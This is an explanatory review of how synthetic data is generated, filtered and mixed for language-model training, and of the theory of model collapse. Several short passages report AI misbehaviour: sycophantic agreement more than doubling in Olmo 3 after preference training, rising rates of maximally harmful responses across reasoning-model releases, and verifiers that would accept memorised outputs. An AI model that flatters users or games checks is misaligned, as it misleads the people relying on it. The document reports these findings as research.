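In rejection sampling, a model answers the same question several times and the developer keeps only the answers that pass a check. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes the standard form for problems with known solutions, in which a program compares each final answer with the correct one and the developer fine-tunes on the answers that match.

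Keeping only a model's correct answers gives more weight to the problems it already solves easily. If a model solves a problem with probability p, n attempts yield np correct answers on average. With four attempts, a problem it solves 90% of the time contributes an average of 3.6 examples, nine times as many as the 0.4 from a problem it solves 10% of the time. The harder problem also has a 66% chance of contributing no examples. Developers can cap the number of answers per problem, but a cap doesn't add examples for problems the model never solved.

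Lucky guesses are another weakness. A model guessing at random on four-option questions will answer correctly at least once in four attempts for 68% of them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents in the physical world, sets a correctness threshold for each kind of task and also favours questions whose sampled answers agree. Favouring agreement makes the filter less likely to keep questions because of lucky guesses, but it again favours easy questions, and a model can make the same mistake every time.

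The K2 team also used repeated attempts to choose questions. It wanted search questions that a model couldn't answer from memory but could answer by searching. It dropped a question if a strong model got it right even once in eight attempts without search, or if an agent with search failed all eight attempts. It also dropped questions that the agent solved too often. Eight attempts are a fairly loose test of memory, since a model with a 10% chance of recalling the answer would still fail all eight 43% of the time.

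Another K2 pipeline, meant to teach a model when to say it doesn't know, has a filter that passes both correct answers and abstentions. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, abstains 30% of the time and is wrong otherwise. Three quarters of the responses that pass will be abstentions, so the filtered data teaches the model to abstain on questions where it is unreliable.

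Rejection sampling normally discards an entire failed attempt, including any good steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026), from the software company JetBrains, kept the good steps for training. A judge model marked each step of the failed coding runs, and the model being trained could see the bad steps but wasn't trained to produce them. Ordinary rejection sampling improved the share of test tasks solved by 2.4%, and this method improved it by 3.7%, to 32.2%. The method falls between the K2 team's policy of keeping most failed attempts and the 801-30B policy of dropping them.

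### Checks that a computer can run

Some requirements are easy for a program to check. The K2 team wrote prompts using 37 types of constraint, such as "the letter z should appear 32 times", with a small program to check each type. The team kept only the responses that met every constraint, which left 8.6 million documents. No step in this procedure checked the quality of the writing.

Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter, because they accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. But someone still has to translate the problem into a formal statement, and the checker will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated statement.

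Errors in the checks can be hard to notice. The K2 team built 9,220 science tasks for reinforcement learning, each with a reference solution and a verifier. In some early tasks, both used the same wrong formula, so the reference solution passed and every correct answer failed. Such a task looks exactly like a very hard one. These shared mistakes were the most common reason that agents wrongly appeared unable to solve a task.

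In response, the team barred the solution and verifier from sharing calculations and added an independent check that substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem. The team also feeds each verifier empty, wrong, cut-off and partly correct answers, all of which it must reject. Even so, some verifiers that tested only a fixed sample of cases would have accepted a lookup table with 25 entries, so the team added a test for memorised outputs.

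### How the 801-30B classifiers came about

*No Second Run* describes a process in which agents do most of the work of building a classifier. It produced filters for advertising, computing and clinical health, among other things, in these steps:

1. A researcher defines the task, for example to recognise pages that are trying to sell something.
2. A strong model draws a sample of pages and labels them. These labels become the evaluation set.
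3. Agents read hundreds to thousands of cases in parallel, look for recurring errors and revise the labelling prompt.
4. The strong model uses the revised prompt to label training data.
5. The developers distil those labels into a small classifier.
6. They score the classifier on the evaluation set, then deploy it or go round again. They can also deploy the prompt itself with a larger model.

The evaluation set catches some failed revisions. All three classifiers lost accuracy in their second version and improved in the third. But *No Second Run* states that the scores measure agreement with the strong model rather than with human judgment.

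An evaluation set might contain 1,000 pages, 100 of them advertisements. The strong model misses 30 because they are written as product reviews. A small classifier that copies it perfectly scores 100% but finds only 70 of the advertisements. If an agent then improves the prompt so that the classifier finds all 100, its score falls to 97%, and the loop counts the improvement as a decline. The second versions of the real classifiers may have scored lower because they got worse, or partly because they stopped copying mistakes in the original labels. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

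For yes-or-no labels, the score narrows the classifier's true accuracy only to a range. If the strong model is right about 90% of pages and the classifier agrees with it on 95%, the classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. It is 95% if every disagreement corrects one of the strong model's errors, and 85% if every disagreement adds a new one. The loop's score is 95% in either case. Because the same strong model labels both the training and the evaluation data, a consistent error such as the missed product reviews appears in both, much like the shared formula in the K2 science tasks.

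Some evidence suggests that errors in a model's quality ratings can be large. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports a test in which three people rated each of 100 pages using the FineWeb criteria. On average, they scored the pages 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did, which matters when the cut-off is 3 out of 5. The typical gap may be smaller, because the researchers chose pages whose classifier scores rose most when a model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia.

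People can also check the labels before a classifier is trained on them. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report on a small model for agents, compared labels from DeepSeek-R1 with manual annotations and admitted a batch to the classifier's training set only if more than 95% matched. Every batch needs human labour, which the 801-30B loop avoids. A similar comparison on a few hundred evaluation pages would need much less labour and would show whether the strong model interprets the task as the researcher does.

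### Preference labels from written principles

Many requests have no correct answer to check against, so developers need labels that show which of two responses is better. In Constitutional AI, a judge model produces these labels by applying written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal reasoning, points out that this leaves people mainly with the job of choosing the principles.

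If the judge gives response A an 80% probability of being better than response B, training minimises −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d), where d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The minimum is at σ(d) = 0.8, or d ≈ 1.4, so the reward model learns a moderate preference for A. If the judge splits its probability evenly, training pulls the two scores together, so the judge's errors do the most damage when it is confident.

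Labels from language models seem to work reasonably well in ordinary use. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites research in which systems trained on an off-the-shelf model's labels did about as well as systems trained on human labels, both at summarising and at helpful and harmless dialogue. It also proposes storing the rules and reasoning steps behind each label, so that an auditor can see why one response was preferred. That would partly address the worry in the Constitutional AI paper that automation obscures how decisions are made.

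*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people readily endorse abstract principles such as "respect autonomy" without having thought about them. Their endorsement therefore doesn't settle whether the principles are good. People may also respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", although the two are meant to be equivalent. This is a serious concern when people's main remaining job is to choose the principles, and the paper suggests testing for it by asking people about such pairs.

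Developers now also produce preference labels without a judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the preference data for Olmo 3. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred response always came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more covered multi-turn conversations.

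Olmo 3 learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. For each response y, let Δ(y) be the increase in log P(y | request) since this stage began. Training minimises −log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)]), where β is a constant that controls how strongly training pushes the model.

The larger model's response is probably better in most pairs, but the formula rewards every difference between the two models' responses, including ones no developer wanted. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with whatever the user says) more than doubled after this stage and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs gave a lower rate than training only on the pairs labelled by model size. Reading the pairs might not have revealed the problem, since the data had no obvious connection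 to sycophancy.

### Where people remain

People still define what a classifier should look for, write principles and choose thresholds, and each of these decisions affects millions of documents. They see far fewer individual items. In the 801-30B project, people review agent runs that other agents have marked as suspicious, and they have two fixed roles when something goes wrong with the data.

When the developers typed "deepseek" into a pilot model, it produced what looked like a secret access key, followed by the same block of configuration text over and over. Another request, for a dinner recommendation, produced a multiple-choice question beginning "Does this sentence make sense?" Agents wrote detectors for these patterns and searched all 1,053 subsets of the training data. People decided which of the matching subsets to investigate first. Agents then traced the faults to poorly cleaned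 configuration files and a badly filtered set of generated questions, and proposed repairs for people to approve or reject.

This arrangement lets a small team investigate far more data than it could read, but these faults passed the filters and affected a model before anyone caught them.

The K2 team also had people inspect the data more directly. It built a command-line tool called party that shows documents picked at random from any part of the corpus, and credits it with uncovering many defects in its pipelines. A person who read one document a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 120,000 in a working year, or only 0.0015% of the web documents. But pipeline faults tend to repeat. If a fault affects 5% of documents, a random sample of 50 will contain at least one example 92% of the time, and a person may recognise the fault even if nobody had thought to write a filter for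 it.

Reading random samples works less well when each document looks fine and the problem lies in the collection as a whole, so some developers choose which documents to read. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) inspected the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples for each classifier, as well as those that rose or fell most from one classifier to another. The K2 team similarly found its excess of prime-number questions among the longest solutions. A random sample of 50 problems would have contained about two such questions, and neither would have looked wrong.

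## Training experiments with generated data

Reading a dataset can reveal faults, but not how much they affect the trained model. To measure that, researchers train models that differ only in their data and compare the results. Nearly all of these comparisons use small models and fairly short training runs.

### How much generated text to mix in

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text came from unfiltered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to generate three kinds of text: web pages rephrased in clear, Wikipedia-like English, web pages rephrased as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from the crawl.

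Each comparison kept the model's design, size, training settings and number of tokens fixed and changed only the data mixture. The researchers measured validation loss, the average of −log P(actual next token) on text kept out of training. This text was English prose from a range of sources, without code or mathematics.

Models trained only on rephrased pages did no better than models trained only on web pages, and models trained only on textbook chapters did clearly worse. With a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text, however, models at the larger data budgets reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone. Models trained on a mixture with one third textbook chapters overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on a mixture with two thirds textbook chapters stayed behind.

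Kang and colleagues then trained about 400 more models on shares of generated text between 0 and 100%. The best share of Wikipedia-like text was near 30% at every scale they tried. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in larger ones, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The 30% figure is only a rough optimum, because this second set of models included no shares between 20% and 50%, and in the main experiments mixtures with 33% and 67% rephrased text had similar losses.

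The speed-up also depends on the baseline. Unfiltered Common Crawl contains a lot of junk, and rewriting its pages cleanly filters out some of it, as Kang and colleagues point out.

### Prompts matter more than the size of the generator

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) started from better web text, using pages that the FineWeb classifier scored 4 or 5 out of 5. In the standard setup, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half original and half generated. They varied the rephrasing prompt, the generator and the source text, and averaged the trained model's scores on twelve benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge, reading, reasoning, common sense and mathematics.

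The original pages alone scored 11.8. When Wikipedia-style rewrites of such pages replaced half of the training text, the score rose to 13.1. Other formats did better, with 14.3 for tutorials, 14.5 for lists of frequently asked questions, 14.8 for tables followed by a question, and 15.3 for maths word problems with worked solutions. DCLM, a web corpus filtered in a different way, scored 13.8 with no generated text, so choosing better web pages can help more than plain rephrasing.

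SYNTH, the corpus built from Wikipedia articles, scored only 10.0 in the same comparison, although its developers had found it far better than Wikipedia itself or educational PDFs. The results don't contradict each other, because the baselines and tests differ, but they show how much a claim of superiority depends on both.

When Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of generated text from 10% to 90%, scores peaked between 60% and 80%, at least twice the best share that Kang and colleagues found. Niklaus and colleagues also used cleaner web text, which should have left less for generated text to add, so the quality of the web text doesn't explain the difference.

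The choice of measure is a more likely explanation. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts ordinary prose, and training on ordinary prose helps with that. Benchmarks consist largely of questions, as do many of the rewritten documents. With the table format, the score on SQuAD, a reading test, was 18.7 points above DCLM's, which alone adds about 1.6 points to an average of twelve tests. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense by having the model choose how a situation continues, the table format scored 7.7 and DCLM scored 9.3. Niklaus and colleagues warn that data can match the format of a test without being better in general. The best share of generated data therefore depends on what the developer wants from the model, and neither figure is a general rule.

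Both groups found that large generators offered little advantage. Kang and colleagues had Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same kind of pages, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mixtures with up to 20% generated text. The 8-billion generator beat the smaller one. The 70-billion generator did no better than the 8-billion one on questions and answers, and consistently worse on Wikipedia-like text. Niklaus and colleagues found an even lower threshold with Google's Gemma 3 models, which wrote the maths problems:

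| Size of trained model | 270M generator | 1B generator | 4B generator | 12B generator | 27B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 6.2B | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

Repeated runs with different random seeds varied by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points, so most of the differences between models above 1 billion parameters are too small to be meaningful. Smaller models do, however, use much less compute. Niklaus and colleagues generated FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens in their four formats, in about 14,700 GPU-hours. An earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 GPU-hours.

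These results apply to rephrasing, where the source page already supplies the facts. Even there, a prompt that had the generator plan its rewrite in several steps worked better with a 4-billion-parameter generator than with a 1-billion-parameter one. A generator that has to solve a difficult problem or invent a coding task must supply much more of the content itself.

The way a generator writes may matter more than its size. SmolLM2, a small open model, produced better training data than a Qwen 3 model of the same size, although it followed instructions less reliably. In a sample of 1,000 maths documents from each, every Qwen document had a distinct problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. But 115 of the Qwen documents began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. Niklaus and colleagues call this repetition template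 collapse, and think it explains Qwen's weaker result. It may be only part of the reason, since SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting. A filter that kept only complete solutions would have kept more of the Qwen data, even though that data trained the worse model.

### One page rewritten 32 times

Developers may also run short of natural text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, using 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model. They kept the real text, the model and the generator (an 8-billion-parameter Llama model) fixed, but set no limit on training compute. To compare the methods at their best, they tuned the training settings separately for each one, including the number of passes through the real text.

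The lowest loss on unseen web pages was 3.55 with real text alone. The generator rewrote each of 164,000 documents in the style of Wikipedia up to 32 times, producing about 3.7 billion tokens. Training with these rewrites lowered the loss to 3.41, meaning that the model gave the actual next token about 15% more probability on (geometric) average. Kim and colleagues estimate that a model trained only on real text would need 1.48 times as much real text to do equally well. The gain had almost levelled off by 32 rewrites per document.

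Rewrites of a page are normally shuffled among unrelated documents. Kim and colleagues instead joined all the rewrites of a page into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end, which raised the factor from 1.48 to 1.64. In another version, they split the original into pieces and had the generator write a passage of reasoning at each break, connecting the text before it to the text after it. This raised the factor to 1.80. Part of the advantage came from longer training, because the best settings for megadocs allowed about five times as many steps before the model began to overfit (to memorise its training text and do worse on new text). With the settings tuned for ordinary rephrasing, megadocs still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

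The generator had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so the small model may have gained some of the generator's knowledge rather than just getting more out of its own text. Kim and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. A model five times as large benefited more from the same generated text, although it should have had less to learn from the generator. But that model was still much smaller than the generator, so the experiment doesn't rule out the explanation. The researchers also measured accuracy on only three fairly easy benchmarks.

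### Why a small experiment can pick the wrong mix

*K2-Horizon* has the clearest example of how a small-scale result can mislead. It compared three mixes of the same sources. The web-heavy mix had 36.8% web text and 4.1% fine-tuning-style data (instructions and questions with answers), the second had 23.0% web text and 13.1% fine-tuning-style data, and the third favoured mathematics. In runs with 1.5 billion parameters, the mix with the most fine-tuning-style data led at every checkpoint and finished with an average of 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, against 36.6 for the web-heavy mix.

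Before choosing a mix, the team trained 33 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on each one and fitted curves that relate loss to model size and the number of training tokens. It extended these curves to training runs of 20 trillion tokens and converted the predicted losses to benchmark scores with formulas fitted to earlier models. At 31.2 billion parameters, the web-heavy mix had the highest predicted score at 57.4, the maths-heavy mix had 56.7, and the mix that had won at small scale was last with 55.1.

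A reversal like this can happen when one kind of data lowers the loss quickly at first but levels off at a higher loss than another kind. Kang and colleagues describe loss after D tokens as L(D) = E + B/D^β, where E is the level that the loss approaches with unlimited data. In an invented example with D in billions, one mix follows 2.2 + 1/√D and another follows 2.0 + 2/√D. After 10 billion tokens, the first mix has the lower loss, 2.52 against 2.63, so an experiment that stopped there would favor it. But the curves cross at 25 billion, and after 100 billion the second mix has the lower loss, 2.20 against 2.30.

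The K2 reversal is only a prediction. The team trained its large models on mixes derived from the web-heavy one, so the other two were never tested at that scale. The prediction extrapolates to about 20 times the size of the largest model used to fit the curves and about 340 times the largest number of tokens. It also isn't a comparison of natural and generated text, because all three mixes contain plenty of both. The predicted order is already reversed at 3.6 billion parameters, the smallest size the team made predictions for, which suggests that the length of training may matter as much as the size of the model.

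I therefore trust small experiments more when they find a large effect, such as the failure of pure textbook data, than when they rank close competitors. Kang and colleagues tested their curves by using runs of up to 100 billion tokens to predict the loss at 200 billion, and the predictions were within 0.41%. But that test only doubled the amount of data, and they extend the same curves to 8 trillion tokens. Their fits suggest that a larger share of rephrased text becomes slightly better with more data and slightly worse with larger models. Niklaus and colleagues repeated the generator comparison on models of up to 6.2 billion parameters, but still trained them on only 21 billion tokens.

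### Training on checked and unchecked answers

The K2 team's argument for not checking solutions implies that training on wrong ones does a model little harm. Most direct tests of this are fine-tuning experiments.

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of correctness. They collected about 41,000 programming problems for which a generator had written both a solution that passed model-written tests and one that failed them. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on either the passing or the failing solutions. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 percentage points higher on coding benchmarks than the one trained on failing solutions.

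That difference is modest, given that the failing solutions passed only 5% of their tests on average, compared with 85% for the others. But it may understate the damage, because both models also trained on good public code, and the hardest problems were probably missing because the generator rarely solved them. The tests were also unreliable, since about half of the rejected solutions in a sample that programmers reviewed passed tests written by people.

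Real filters also change which problems remain in the data. When Gureja and colleagues required solutions to pass two tests instead of one, the trained model improved by 3 points. Requiring more than two made the model worse and removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. In another experiment, they accepted solutions that passed just 60% of their tests and varied the difficulty of the problems. Training on 40% hard and 20% easy problems gave a score 6 points higher than training on 20% hard and 40% easy ones. A strict filter can therefore harm the model more by removing hard problems than it helps by removing wrong answers.

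In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared filters for reasoning models' training data. They generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 of the remaining answers. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) tested verification on recordings of agents working at a command line, in a single workspace or across several. It kept the pool of tasks fixed, but not the number of recordings.

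| Study | Training material | Score with checked data | Score with unchecked data | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Maths answers | 40.0 | 41.6 | 31,600 in both |
| *Terminal-Universe* | Agent runs, one workspace | 56.4 | 56.0 | 25,400 checked, 35,100 unchecked |
| *Terminal-Universe* | Agent runs, several workspaces | 55.4 | 53.2 | 3,500 checked, 7,100 unchecked |

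In the maths comparison, a GPT model checked the answers, and training on a random selection worked better than training on the answers it approved. On code and science, some filters did slightly better than random selection, but none clearly beat training on all 63,200 answers, so Guha and colleagues dropped the filtering step. The agent results favour checking on the harder tasks, where training on half the data gave a higher score, but the scores' margins of error are 2 to 3 points, about as large as the difference.

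Results for generated maths problems are similarly mixed. In *SPARQ* (2025), a filter based on how often a model solved each problem helped very slightly with a small dataset and hurt with a larger one. The selected problems often had invalid answers, yet fine-tuning on them still worked.

Verification seems more important in reinforcement learning. *S³-R1* (2026) trained a model to search for information and answer questions, and the model did worse when its developers skipped the final check on the generated questions. They attribute the drop to noisy or unsolvable questions. This is consistent with the K2 team's use of verifiers for reinforcement learning. However, none of these experiments tests the team's claim about pre-training on trillions of unchecked tokens. Fine-tuning experiments, which mostly used tens of thousands of examples, are a poor substitute for such a test.

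### Rare facts, style and conduct

Forgetting a rare fact barely changes a model's average loss. Suppose the name of an obscure river appears once in a million tokens. If a model forgets it and the loss on that token rises by 5, the average rises by 0.000005, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. Kang and colleagues found that generated text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text. Models trained on their best mixtures still had a lower loss than models trained on web text alone, but that could be true even if they had forgotten thousands of rare names. Benchmark averages have the same weakness, because better answers to common questions can offset worse answers to unusual ones.

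Style has also received little attention. Niklaus and colleagues measured the variety of the generated documents but not of the trained model's writing. Kang and colleagues looked at the range of words in the training data, and Kim and colleagues measured only loss and accuracy. A model could score well on all of these measures and still write about everything in much the same way.

Kang and colleagues say they did not examine safety in depth. Guha and colleagues tested their finished models with 400 harmful requests and counted how often a judge model gave a response the maximum harmfulness score. The rate was 14.5% for the model they started from, then 36.8%, 42.8% and 55.5% for three successive releases, while scores on reasoning tests rose. The last release had no training data meant to make it safe. The comparison is uncontrolled because the releases differ in the source and amount of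 their data, so it can't identify which change raised the rate, but it does show that better reasoning scores are no evidence of better conduct.

### One round and many

In the pre-training experiments, an existing generator writes text and a new model trains on it once. The generators had learned largely from human-written text, and most of the successful mixtures add more natural text. If the new model then becomes the next generator, it can pass on only what it has kept. If each round lost 3% of the remaining rare facts and nothing restored them, 97% would remain after one round and the benchmarks would probably look fine, but only 54% would remain after twenty rounds.

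Real losses may not build up so steadily. Fresh natural text can restore what a generator has dropped. A good verifier can remove some errors before they spread, but a biased one can make the same mistake in every round. These effects depend on what developers carry over between rounds, so they can't be measured in a single round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) therefore studies the immediate gain from verified data separately from its long-run effect, starting with a model simple enough to analyse mathematically.

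## The theory of repeated training on generated data

The simplest generator that can collapse is a normal distribution, the bell curve. It has only two parameters to learn, the mean μ and the variance σ², so a few lines of algebra describe the whole process.

### Collapse in a bell curve

We draw n numbers from the curve and estimate μ by their average x̄, and σ² by their average squared distance from x̄. These are the maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed numbers most probable. We then discard the numbers, draw n new ones from the fitted curve, fit again and repeat.

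The estimated variance is slightly too small on average, because x̄ lies closer to the numbers it came from than μ does: Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)². The first term after the equals sign averages nσ², and the second averages σ², because an average of n numbers has variance σ²/n. Dividing the difference by n gives (1 − 1/n)σ², so each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is about 37% of the original.

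Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays at σ², but the variance in any single run still goes to zero. With 100 samples, each estimate is typically about 14% too high or too low. A 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 1.14 × 0.86, or 98%, of the variance, and fifty such pairs leave about 37%. The average stays at σ² because the variance grows in a few runs. Without the correction, the bias also shrinks the variance, and the median run keeps only about 13% of it after 100 rounds.

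Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to n. That sounds reassuring for training sets of trillions of tokens, but for a rare fact the number that matters is how often that fact appears. They also studied a model that is just a table of word frequencies and draws a new corpus from the table in each round. A word that appears λ times in the original text is still there after k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). For a large corpus, their recursion gives these figures:

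| Appearances in the original text | Present after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

Once a word is gone, no later round can bring it back, but the losses slow down because the surviving words become more common. A word that starts with one copy has an expected count of one in every later round, so the 16% of such words that last ten rounds appear an average of about six times each in the tenth. A real language model generalises and might reconstruct some of what is missing from its training data, which this theoretical model can't do.

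### Training only on the newest model's output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) give the best-known account of collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses the rare cases in the tails of a distribution, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied. They name three sources of error: finite samples, models that can't represent the true distribution, and imperfect training procedures. In the bell curve example above, the only source of error is finite samples.

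Their theorem concerns normal distributions fitted with bias-corrected estimates and a fixed sample size. Their general setup lets each training set mix data from the newest model, data from the previous round and original data, but the theorem assumes that all the data comes from the newest model. (*Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed an error in the published text, which had set the newest model's share to zero instead of the previous round's.) Under these assumptions, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance between the fitted and original distributions grows without limit.

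Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that a curve can shrink to a point while its expected distance from the original grows without limit because its mean drifts, which has nothing to do with lost tails. Each round moves the mean by a random step whose variance is the current variance divided by n. With the corrected variance estimate, the expected variance never falls, so the expected squared drift after k rounds is kσ²/n. In almost every run the steps shrink towards zero and the mean settles, but rare runs with growing variance keep the expected drift increasing. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected squared steps shrink each round and add up to σ², so the expected distance stays bounded. The theorem's infinite distance therefore depends on which of two standard variance formulas is used, while the loss of variance happens with either.

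Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and the same experiment can count as collapse under one definition but not another. For example, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on its predecessor's continuations of Wikipedia text. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, an early version of the results shows perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rising at first, then levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This isn't collapse if the definition requires error to keep growing, but later models also produced text that the first model would never have written, which is collapse under another definition. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the degradation was minor.

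### Keeping the real data

Suppose the generated data are added to the old data instead of replacing them, and only the mean is unknown. After i rounds, the average of all the data so far is m. The next batch comes from a curve centred on m, so its average is m + e, where e is a random error with variance σ²/n. The new overall average is (i·m + m + e)/(i + 1), or m + e/(i + 1). Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its error moves the average less. The squared errors add up to (σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), where the sum in the second parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

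In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved the same result for linear regression, which predicts a response from a weighted sum of d features. With T examples per round and noise of variance σ², the first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that replacing the data each round multiplies this error by the number of rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that accumulating the data instead multiplies it by at most 1.64.

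The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the features are independent with equal variance, and that T is at least d + 2. Every round reuses the same inputs with newly generated responses, adds the same number of examples, and has the same amount of noise. Nobody filters or deletes any data.

Part of the benefit comes simply from having more data. To separate the two effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a training set that grows just as fast but consists entirely of the newest model's output. For the simple average, the expected squared errors compare as follows, with the first model's error set to 1:

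| Rounds | Replace the data | Growing set, all from the newest model | Accumulate real and generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

A larger training set slows the growth of error so that it rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training rounds, but the error stops growing only if the old data stay in the set.

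But bounded error is a modest guarantee. After 100 rounds the accumulated set is 100 times as large, yet the estimate is worse than the first one. Its error is 1.63, whereas 100 batches of real data would have given 0.01. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. This model has collapsed badly by that definition, but not by the accumulation theorem's, which requires error to grow without limit.

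Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. These stories served as the real data, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them. Replacing the stories with each model's own output raised the loss, while adding the output to the stories kept the loss level or lowered it. With an image model trained on faces, the error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation works only under certain regularity conditions.

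A third arrangement keeps the real data and adds only the latest model's output. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that this avoids collapse if the share of generated data is small. But *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theorem on "strong model collapse" in which as little as 0.1% generated data can halt progress.

These results are easier to reconcile with the simple average. If a share s of the data comes from a generator whose mean is off by b, adding more of the same mixture moves the estimate towards μ + s·b rather than μ. With s = 0.001 and b equal to one standard deviation, progress stops at an error of 0.001 standard deviations, which would take about a million real samples to reach. A developer with a few thousand examples would never notice this limit, but one with trillions of tokens might. However, the single-round experiments in which about 30% rephrased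 text worked best suggest that generated data can bring gains that these theoretical models leave out.

### A verifier that answers yes or no

Developers usually filter generated data, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* adds a filter to the theory. It also uses linear regression, where y = x·θ* + noise and the task is to learn the true weights θ*. The first estimate comes from real data. The model then generates responses, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next estimate uses only the accepted responses. The real data are not used again, so without the verifier the setup would be the replacement setting.

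The verifier's knowledge is a ball of radius r around a centre θ_c. The ball contains θ* but may not be centred on it, and the distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. The verifier accepts a response y if |y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c, where σ_c allows for noise. It does not reveal θ_c or r.

The proof reduces this to a problem in one dimension. For example, the real data could be numbers with a true mean of 0 and a known variance of 1. The average of 100 of them has an expected squared error of 0.01. The generator draws new numbers around that average, and the verifier keeps those within 1 of its own centre c (about 68% of them). The average of the accepted numbers is the new estimate.

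The filter pulls the estimate towards c, leaving about 29% of the gap after each round. This reduces variance, the random error from having only 100 real numbers, but it brings in part of the verifier's bias. If there are plenty of accepted numbers, the error after one round is about (0.71c)² + 0.29²/100. Repeating the process gives these expected squared errors:

| Verifier's centre c | Real data only | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | Many rounds |
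|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 0.0100 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0210 | 0.0336 | 0.0381 | 0.0400 |

The slightly biased verifier in the second row helps a great deal in the first round and does a little harm after that. A developer who tested only one round would see a large improvement and might expect further improvement from more rounds.

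Whether a verifier helps also depends on how accurate the generator already is. With 100 real numbers, one round reduces the error if c is within about 0.13 of the truth. With 10,000 real numbers, the first estimate is much better, so c has to be within about 0.013. A verifier that improves a weak model can therefore make a strong one worse, much as reviewers with a fixed error rate do more harm once a generator makes few mistakes.

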